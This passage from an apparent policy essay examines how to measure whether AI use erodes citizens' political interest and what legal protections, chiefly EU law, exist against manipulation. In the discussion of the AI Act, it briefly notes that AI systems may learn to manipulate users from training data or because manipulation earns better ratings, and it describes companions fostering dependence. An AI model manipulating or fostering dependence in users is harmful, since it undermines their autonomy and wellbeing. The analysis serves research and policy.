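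A different objection is that associations do not necessarily help democracy. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied 229 German towns and cities between the wars. Where the density of clubs was one standard deviation higher, people joined the Nazi Party at least 15 percent faster. Many of these clubs, such as choirs and animal breeders' societies, had no political purpose, but they brought party members into contact with possible recruits. In German states with more stable governments, the party did not recruit faster where the density of clubs was higher.

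McAdam's volunteers and the early Nazis both joined through people they knew. If AI companions weakened such ties, both extremist parties and citizens trying to win back lost influence would find recruiting harder. But a ruler who already controls the police and the courts needs recruits much less than his opponents do.

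## Detecting a drift of preferences across a population

Suppose interest in local government fell by one point a year, on a 100-point scale, in a country where nearly everyone used AI. An annual survey might record the fall but could not show that AI caused it. There would be hardly any non-users for comparison, and scandals, recessions and new generations of voters also change opinions.

The survey might also show no change. Residents who rate their satisfaction with their say over the council probably compare how much say they have with how much they expect, so if both shrink together, their ratings stay the same.

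Asking people to rate someone else as well as themselves is a partial remedy. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues reported a survey in which people in China and Mexico rated their own say in government and that of several invented people. Chinese respondents rated themselves higher than Mexican respondents did. But about 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below an invented man who lacked clean water, could not vote and suffered in silence. A survey that described the same invented resident every year could detect a change in standards. If people rated her influence at 20 points in 2026 and 35 in 2036, they would have come to expect less.

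### Withholding, delaying and withdrawing access

Researchers can best tell what AI causes when they assign access to it at random. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a study in which some students were allowed to use AI while learning about a topic and others were forbidden to. About 62 percent of the first group used it, compared with 1 percent of the second. Such a ban works for a study session, but few people would accept one that lasted years. Those who did would still live among people who use AI. If they stopped going to council meetings because their neighbors had stopped, the two groups would look alike.

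A government can cut off a whole country's access to an AI system, as Italy's data protection authority did when it had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the productivity of software developers there fell by 8.7 percent in the first week. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) also found a sizable drop in output, but it was brief because Italians found ways around the block. These workarounds weaken any estimate of the ban's effect, since some of the people counted as cut off still had access.

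Staggered rollouts made the studies of television and broadband possible, but AI services usually reach everyone with an internet connection on the same day, although companies release some features country by country or to a random share of users first. Even when a rollout is well recorded, researchers can miss a drift. Suppose an app lowers interest in politics by one point for each year of use, and reaches one town in 2026 and another in 2028. A researcher who compares the towns during 2028 sees interest fall by one point in both and concludes that the app has no effect. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that a standard method makes such comparisons. Comparing against a town that doesn't have the app yet avoids the mistake, but no such town remains once the last one gets it.

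Once nearly everyone has AI, researchers can still measure its effects by paying people to give it up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either one day or 14. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The 14-day group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

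These participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help when they went without it. Ordinary assistants, not only companions, might therefore reduce the everyday contact through which organizers find recruits. The result needs to be replicated, however. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Everyone in the study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who rely on it heavily were probably missing. The study did not measure voting, protest or membership in groups.

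Studies that have people stop using AI can also miss lasting damage. If three years of AI use had changed what someone wanted, two weeks without it might not reverse the change. In the experiment on X's feed, for example, switching the algorithm on changed opinions, but switching it off did not.

### How many people a study needs

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by about 0.10 standard deviations, but an overall measure of political knowledge by only 0.033. Even with nearly 20,000 participants, the study could not distinguish the smaller effect from zero.

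For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²*

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations (SD). The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists. Kalla's hidden chatbot persuasion had an estimated effect of 0.034 SD. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, a study needs 15.7 / 0.034², or about 13,600 people in each group.

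A study needs fewer participants to detect a drift in preferences if researchers also question everyone beforehand and the later answers correlate with the earlier ones. If the correlation is *ρ*, the required number of participants is multiplied by *1 − ρ²*.

| Effect (SD) | People per group, no earlier answers | People per group, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 | 89 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 |
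| 0.034 | 13,600 | 6,900 |
| 0.021 | 35,600 | 18,200 |

The last row gives a benchmark for slow change. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that the gap between Americans' feelings toward their own party and the other party has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. A single year's growth is almost impossible to detect, but by 2020 the total was nearly 0.9 SD.

Real studies need more people than the formula gives. In the student experiment, permission to use AI raised the share of students who used it by 61 percentage points. At that rate, an effect of 0.034 SD on users would appear as only 0.021 SD across the whole group, and the study would need about 36,600 people per group. To capture effects that spread between neighbors, researchers would have to assign whole towns, which requires still more people because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other. If they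 surveyed 200 people in each town and 1 percent of the variation in answers lay between towns, they would need about 40,600 people, or some 200 towns, per group.

Combining several studies costs less than running one large one. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools several experiments in which people left Facebook, and finds an average gain in well-being of 0.05 SD, which is distinguishable from zero. Researchers could do the same for AI and political interest if they agreed now on which questions to ask. Pooling would make the estimate more precise, but it would not supply the missing comparison group.

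### Following people, models and words

In a *panel* survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly. If participants agree to share their usage records, researchers can see whether their interest in politics fell after they began using AI more. Allcott and colleagues linked survey answers to Meta's records and state voting files, so they did not have to rely on people's memories. But a panel alone can't establish which change caused the other, because people who have lost interest in politics may turn to AI for entertainment.

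Panels can also change the people in them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. Asking a woman about her town council every year keeps reminding her of it, so a panel might miss a decline among people who aren't surveyed. Questioning a fresh sample alongside the panel would show how large this effect is.

Averages can also hide a drift. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month trial of ordinary chatbot use, sets out two opposite possibilities, that chatbots moderate people's views or that they mirror them. Mirroring would push liberals and conservatives apart but could leave the average unchanged, so researchers should also report the spread of answers.

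Another approach is to monitor the AI systems by asking every new version of a model the same political questions. This can catch a change like those to Grok within hours, long before a survey of citizens could. However, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models' political scores shift substantially with the format of the answers, and that their survey answers can become statistically random after researchers correct for the order of the options. A single score can also mislead because a model may lean one way overall and the other way on a particular topic, according to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). Monitors would therefore need many questions, asked in several formats and kept the same from one version to the next. Even then, they would learn only what people might read, not how it affected them.

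Companies can also analyze conversations without exposing them, by having AI models sort them into categories and releasing only the totals, much as the study of Claude did. These totals could reveal a fall in the share of conversations about complaints or organizing. But that share would also fall if millions of new users came for help with homework.

Behavior alone does not reveal what people want. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rationally she pursues them from her actions without further assumptions. A woman who watches videos all evening may not care about the council, or she may care but find it hard to stop watching, and her viewing record would be the same either way.

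Chatbots overuse certain words, which offers a rare way to trace their influence on people's language. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked for these words in 22.1 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts. They chose speech because it is often impossible to tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. Comparing mostly 2019–2021 with 2023–2025, they found that 20 such words became moderately more common overall, while the frequency of a set of synonyms barely changed. "Surpass" went from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words. The rise in "delve", the best-known example, was not statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" became less common.

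Anderson and colleagues do not settle what caused the change, since some of these words may have been spreading anyway. Podcast hosts who discuss technology also see AI-written text more often than most people. If the words did come from chatbots, then a model's word choices can spread into people's speech, but a citizen who starts saying "surpass" may still want what she wanted before. No similar set of words would reveal a weaker interest in politics.

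### Estimating drift from a service's own records

Recommender systems keep records of what they showed each user and what she chose. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed using these records to predict, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

Their method trains a model to estimate a user's next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the model predicts her next choice from its estimate, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers then adjust the model when its predictions don't match her actual choices. To test a new recommender, they let it pick items for a simulated user, have the model predict her choice, add that choice to her history, and repeat.

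They then compare her predicted preferences with a path they consider safe. One such path keeps her initial preferences. The other is how her preferences would develop if she saw random recommendations. Let *V[x, u]* be the value of item *x* to someone with preferences *u*. If she chooses item *x(t)* at step *t*, has preferences *u(t)* under the recommender and would have had preferences *s(t)* on the safe path, the departure is the expected sum, over all steps, of

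*V[x(t), u(t)] − V[x(t), s(t)]*

A user's preferences have moved far from the safe path when she enjoys things she would not have enjoyed on it. To discourage this, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender to maximize the sum of three equally weighted scores: the value of her choices by her current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had under random recommendations.

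| Preferences used to score her choices | No penalty | Penalty, trained on the simulated users | Penalty, trained on the learned model of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

The penalty removed most of the harm, as measured by the two safe standards, even when the recommender learned only from the estimated model. It also reduced engagement by about 30 percent, a loss that a company that sells advertising would be reluctant to accept.

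The estimates ranked recommenders more accurately than they measured harm. For the recommender without a penalty, the learned model estimated the last score in the table at 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. The researchers could detect this error only because they had invented the users and knew their preferences exactly, which nobody could do with real people. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which these simulated users mostly lacked. In a service's records, a citizen who stops reading about politics because she thinks voting is futile would look like someone whose tastes had changed.

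### Asking people about their own change

Researchers can also ask people whether they approve of how they have changed, but the answer depends on when they ask. Kanwal and Tran judge approval by the preferences a person has after the change, so someone who has gradually stopped wanting a say will approve of having stopped. Franklin and colleagues also note that people may not report their preferences honestly and that a question's wording can influence the answer. Showing people what they said several years earlier, and asking them why their answers have changed, would at least reveal changes they had not noticed.

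*DeliberationBench* (2026) instead compares changes of attitude after a chat with AI to an outside standard, the changes seen in *deliberative polls*. In these polls, a cross-section of citizens study an issue, discuss it and then give their opinions. Participants in the chatbot study rated policy proposals on one of twelve topics and exchanged two to ten messages with a chatbot. If chatbots changed people's attitudes much as discussion with fellow citizens does, the change would be less suspicious. But this standard covers views on particular proposals, and a person could hold the same views as a well-informed citizen and still not care enough to act on them.

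### Indicators for noticing, objecting and organizing

Since no method is sufficient, it makes sense to follow several indicators for each step of correction and see whether they fall together.

Surveys of political knowledge can help show whether citizens would notice a loss of influence. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2025 survey, 70 percent of Americans could name all three branches of government, up from 65 percent a year earlier. This result is mildly reassuring, but the question tests knowledge of how institutions are supposed to work. Someone could name all three branches without knowing that one had handed its decisions to software. Questions about recent local decisions would be a better test.

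Indicators of whether people object include their sense of influence and the complaints they make. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, a median of 74 percent said elected officials don't care what people like them think. People who feel ignored may be angry or resigned, so surveys should also ask whether they want more influence. When Pew asked Americans about AI in June 2025, about six in ten wanted more control over how it is used in their own lives, and half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

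The number of complaints is a weaker indicator now that AI makes them easy to write, because it could rise while the number of people who feel strongly falls. Officials could correct for this by asking a sample of complainants what they did next.

Signs of organizing include membership, turnout and protest. American union membership was 9.9 percent of employees in 2024, about half the 1983 rate. Most of that decline came before chatbots, so only a change in its pace would suggest that AI had an effect. Recent turnout has been high in the United States and Germany and low in Britain. There are many recent examples of protest. Organizers estimated that nearly seven million Americans joined the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump in October 2025. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to the data centers that run AI, reported that such opposition blocked or delayed about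 $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025.

These protests and polls are strong evidence that AI has not yet caused a large, general decline in people's willingness to object. The protesters had found one another, and many of them objected to AI or to what they saw as a loss of democratic control.

But a slow decline could be under way at the same time. If demand for political correction had fallen by 0.021 SD a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the total decline would be about 0.08 SD. Two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect a difference of at least about 0.125 SD, which the decline would take six years to reach at that rate. An unpopular president or a sharp rise in electricity bills could easily move opinion by more than that in the other direction.

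Visible protest is also weak evidence of how people would respond to losses that are hard to see. A data center has neighbors who can hear it and who pay for electricity, whereas a council that quietly follows an AI system's recommendations gives people nothing visible to protest against. The people protesting now grew up before chatbots. As with Italy's commercial television, an effect on children might not show in surveys until they are adults. Today's eighteen-year-olds are therefore a useful baseline, if someone asks them now the questions researchers will want to ask eighteen-year-olds in the 2030s.

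## Legal protection against manipulation and the claim to cognitive liberty

Even if researchers found that an AI system had weakened people's interest in politics, a court could act only if someone had broken a law. Most laws against manipulation protect people from scams, injuries and bad purchases. The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its ban on manipulation would probably not cover the changes that matter most to whether citizens try to correct a loss of political influence.

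### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has applied since February 2025, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains. The Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) are not binding, but they are the fullest official reading of the ban. Someone must have sold or used the AI system, and four further things must all be true:

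- *Technique*: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- *Aim or effect*: the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior.
- *Impaired decision*: they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- *Significant harm*: that decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

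The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earns it better ratings from people. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist, so an open guilt trip might count. However, it doesn't cover "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against any likely significant harm.

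The harm condition is the hardest to meet. The main types of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Broader harm to society can make these worse, but the European Commission does not list it as a main type. Authorities may consider how many people a system affects and how long the effects last, but the effect on each person must still be material and significant. Tiny losses of political interest across a million people would therefore not add up to a breach, even though a tiny average change can determine whether a movement starts.

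Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It does not separately require that a system impair these people's ability to make an informed decision, because that ability may already be reduced. Loneliness and grievances do not qualify as vulnerabilities under this provision because anyone can experience them, but exploiting them could still violate Article 5(1)(a).

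### A chatbot, a feed and a companion

The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to three systems used by adults: the partisan chatbot and the video feed from the earlier cases, and an AI companion that discourages its user from seeing other people.

| Condition | Partisan chatbot | Feed | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably met | Probably not met | Met if it exploits guilt or dependence |
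| Aim or effect | Aim met, effect doubtful | Doubtful | Met if users give up friends or groups |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful if the slant is slight | Probably not met | Arguable |
| Significant harm | Probably not met | Probably not met | Met only if the psychological harm is serious |

The European Commission expects lawful persuasion to be accurate and open about its aims, so the chatbot's hidden purpose counts against it. Under the Commission's guidelines, interference with forming opinions can also count as an impairment, and an authority need only show that the distortion is likely, not that it changed anyone's vote. But a minor influence isn't enough, and Kalla's hidden chatbot barely influenced its users. Even a strong influence would probably fail the harm condition, because voting differently doesn't damage a person's health or finances.

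The European Commission's political examples include a chatbot that pushes discontented migrants toward extremism and violence. A chatbot that calmed the same people until they stopped objecting to anything would be much harder to bring under the ban.

Since engineers tuned the feed only for clicks, its effect on political interest is incidental. An authority would have a stronger case against the far-sighted recommender in the earlier click example, which gives up clicks now to change the viewer's tastes. Even then, it's hard to name a decision that the feed has impaired. A government that used AI to bury news of a protest, however, might meet the first condition, because the European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another.

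The company must also have been able to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone has measured how feeds affect political interest, so a company could plausibly claim that it could not have known.

AI companions come closest to the ban. One of the European Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behavior. In another, a companion merely becomes more appealing and engaging, which is lawful if it isn't likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. A woman who skips union meetings to talk to a companion but is otherwise well would probably have no case. A child might have one under Article 5(1)(b), because damage to a child's social development and relationships counts as harm under the Commission's guidelines.

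Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission argues that such severe penalties are a reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, which is a serious gap if the government is the manipulator. National authorities enforce the bans, in a system the Future of Privacy Forum calls "highly fragmented and decentralized". No penalty under either ban appears to have been published so far.

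### Platforms, feeds and political advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to regulating the feed. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. A regulator can enforce this duty without identifying a manipulative technique or a particular person's bad decision. The DSA also bans deceptive interfaces on platforms, makes platforms explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and requires the largest ones to offer a feed not based on profiling.

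That choice does little for users if a platform makes it hard to keep. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that setting instead of returning them to the profiled feed. The experiment on X's feed suggests that even a lasting choice may come too late for some users.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for its misleading blue check marks, inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. On 6 February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA through features such as infinite scroll and notifications. *Beyond Transparency* describes this as the EU's first direct action against addictive design as a violation in itself. A similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram followed in July, according to Fakti.bg's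 *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. Companies can contest preliminary findings before the Commission decides. A rule against compulsive scrolling might leave people more time for politics, though none of these actions concerned a loss of political interest.

Chatbots are harder to classify under the DSA because they write their own answers instead of publishing users' posts, though a chatbot that searches the web could count as a search engine.

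The partisan chatbot is more likely to break the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to label political ads and identify who paid for them. Online advertisers may target people only with personal data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as their political opinions. If the governing party paid for the chatbot's slant, it would have to disclose the payment. If the chatbot's owner slanted it out of conviction, the slant might not count as advertising. Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU in 2025 rather than comply, which removed some targeted propaganda but also a cheap way for new movements to reach people.

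### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would extend the DSA's ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, and would let the Commission fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

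Two definitions in the Digital Fairness Act would make such cases easier to bring. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, and that personal circumstances could make someone vulnerable. An adult whose grief or isolation was severe enough to impair her judgment might therefore get protection that Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act denies her. Breaking one of the new digital rules would also be unfair in itself. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* notes that authorities would no longer have to show that the practice was likely to distort an average consumer's decision.

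According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. For adults, the Digital Fairness Act would let users switch such features off rather than ban them. According to a Czech news report, *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času* (Centrum.cz), this would also apply to AI chatbots that prompt people to keep talking.

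Critics wanted the features to be off until a user turns them on. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper from a European network of digital rights groups, had asked for this and argued that platform design affects how people take part in democratic life. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written after the Commission published its proposal, EDRi's adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objected that the proposal left it to users to opt out. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called the opt-out a "historic mistake for both our health and our democracy", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

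The critics are probably right about the default, because someone whose tastes have changed to suit a feed has little reason to look for the switch. But even a better default would protect people mainly as consumers. The Commission estimates that the law would prevent €13.7 billion of losses a year, which Domínguez de Olazábal says includes the value of lost time. The estimate does not include the value of citizens' interest in how they are governed.

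### Beyond the EU

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closest to describing the problem. Countries that join it agree to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, and this protection isn't limited to deception or commerce. But the wording is broad, each country chooses how to apply it to private companies, and the convention sets no fines. It also exempts activities that protect national security. A citizen would still need a national law to rely on.

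China has had specific rules for human-like AI services since 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 told companies not to design such services to replace social relationships, control users psychologically or make them addicted. Companies would have to watch for dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. On paper, these requirements would be better than the EU's ban at covering the companion that discourages outside ties. But the same draft prohibited content that endangers national security or spreads rumors that disrupt social order, so it would stop a companion from helping its user organize against the government.

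American states have mostly required warnings. New York requires AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires similar reminders for minors, along with procedures for users who mention suicide, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Legislators removed a ban on unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back from an earlier version of the Californian bill. None of these provisions would stop a companion from persuading a user not to attend a union meeting.

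About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertising, and not all require a disclaimer, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. These laws target false pictures and recordings, usually of candidates, so they would not apply to a chatbot that uses accurate facts to make people content.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, limits how much further states can go. In 2025 a federal judge struck down California's law against deceptive election deepfakes, in a case brought by the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris. The Supreme Court had held in 2012 that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, but said it was not dealing with feeds that respond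 only to how users behave online. A feed tuned purely for clicks might therefore have less protection, and be easier to regulate, than one whose owner wants to promote a political view.

Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were, at an early stage of a lawsuit. The case concerned a teenager who died by suicide after using a Character.AI companion. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on the question.

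### Freedom of thought and cognitive liberty

Human rights law applies even outside commerce and elections. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought and the right to hold opinions without interference. Governments may restrict speech for reasons such as public safety, but the UN Human Rights Committee interprets the covenant as allowing no restrictions on thought or opinion.

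This absolute protection is hard to apply because no interference can be justified. Judges therefore have to define interference narrowly, or every advertisement and school lesson would violate human rights. Courts have rarely had to decide what counts as interference. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right should protect people from having to reveal their thoughts, from punishment for them, and from "impermissible alteration" of them. This wording doesn't settle which ways of changing someone's thoughts are impermissible.

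*Cognitive liberty* is a claimed right to control one's own thinking without unwanted interference. Activists and scholars began using the term around 2000, at first largely in arguments about drugs and brain technology. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel gave it a more precise legal form in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014). They distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs or electrical stimulation, from indirect ones, such as speech, which reach people through their senses. They would generally forbid direct interventions without consent. Because people usually have some control over how they respond to speech, they would generally permit indirect influence, with exceptions for influence that bypasses that control.

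AI makes this distinction harder to apply. A chatbot's arguments are in words, which a person can in principle reject, but they often come too fast for her to check. A feed that changes her tastes over three years never presents her with an argument to reject.

In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), the legal scholar Nita Farahany defines cognitive liberty as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. She proposes to establish it by updating how courts interpret existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. Much of her book is about devices that read brain activity, but she also discusses manipulation through ordinary products such as addictive apps.

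Lawmakers have paid more attention to devices. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data that one of its headsets had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It extends some safeguards to other data, such as eye movements, when they are used to infer a mental state.

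| Source | Covers devices that act on or read the brain | Covers influence by words or feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought in human rights law | Yes | In principle, but courts have not said when |
| Bublitz and Merkel | Yes, with a presumption against direct interventions | Only if it bypasses a person's control |
| Farahany | Yes | Yes, if it amounts to manipulation |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Possibly, through the general protection of mental integrity |
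| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes | Mostly no |

None of the AI systems in the experiments on political opinion interacted directly with anyone's brain, so a law limited to neurotechnology would not have applied to them.

### Four objections

Bublitz himself warned against inventing rights for the brain in *Novel Neurorights* (2022), where he criticized several proposals for treating brain technology as more exceptional than it is and for neglecting existing rights. If every new device produced a new right, each right would carry less weight, and a court might infer that the old ones never covered the mind. This is a good reason to prefer Farahany's approach of reinterpreting existing rights. Human rights law already protects thought, but judges lack an account of which influences violate that protection.

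A harder problem is that people have a right to persuade and to be persuaded. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda, because this requirement burdened their right to receive it. A ban on very persuasive chatbots would restrict listeners in the same way, and it might stop citizens from using AI to recruit support for winning back their influence. A rule against hidden sponsorship would be easier to defend, since users could still hear the argument. But it probably wouldn't make the argument much less persuasive, since labels didn't reduce the persuasiveness of AI-written messages in the experiment.

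Governments could also use laws against manipulation to suppress their critics. Russia imprisons people for spreading "false information" about its army, and any ruler could describe an opposition chatbot as a threat to citizens' autonomy. Democracies face a milder version of this risk. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that were free of ideological bias, which leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral. The best safeguard is to regulate methods, such as hiding a sponsor or omitting an off switch, rather than opinions. Independent courts should apply the rules, including to the government itself. This would reduce the danger in a democracy but not in a country where the ruler controls the courts.

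The last objection is that a court needs someone to hold responsible, and it applies only to drift, where nobody intended the result. Yet the law often holds companies responsible for side effects. A factory owner who poisons a river, for example, usually can't escape liability by saying that he didn't mean to. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, so a company that chooses such a model can foresee the designs even if it never planned them. Shared responsibility is harder to deal with. If a citizen uses five feeds and two chatbots and loses interest in politics, nobody can say how much of the decline each company caused.

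### Duties to measure and disclose

Lawmakers could instead require companies to find out what their systems do and publish the results. This wouldn't require officials to decide what citizens should want, or anyone to prove that a particular person was harmed.

Parts of such a system exist. The DSA makes the largest platforms publish their risk assessments, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Under the AI Act, a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists four systemic risks that companies with the most capable models should assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. But the code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, which fits a covert campaign better than a feed whose effects nobody planned. California will require companies that offer AI companions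 to report each year on how they respond to users who mention suicide, but not on whether their users spend less time with other people.

A stronger duty would require a company to withhold a new feature from a random group of users, ask users with and without it the same few questions about their political knowledge, political interest and group memberships, and publish the difference with its margin of error. A service with a hundred million users could easily survey enough people to detect a very small effect.

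Companies should not choose the questions or keep the answers. They could pick questions unlikely to show a problem, and a database of users' political opinions would be valuable to campaigns and dangerous if a government obtained it. Independent researchers could hold the answers and release only totals.

In the United States, mandatory disclosure faces a constitutional obstacle. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would probably have forced them to take positions on contested questions. Courts accept compelled disclosure more readily when it is purely factual and uncontroversial. An experiment's result is a fact, but a company would certainly dispute what it meant, so a requirement to disclose it might not count as uncontroversial.

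Publishing the size of an effect would change a company's legal position, because the company could no longer claim that the effect was unforeseeable. Publication would not make anyone change a profitable product, though, and the contented viewer in the earlier example might read that her feed had lowered her interest in the council and keep watching.
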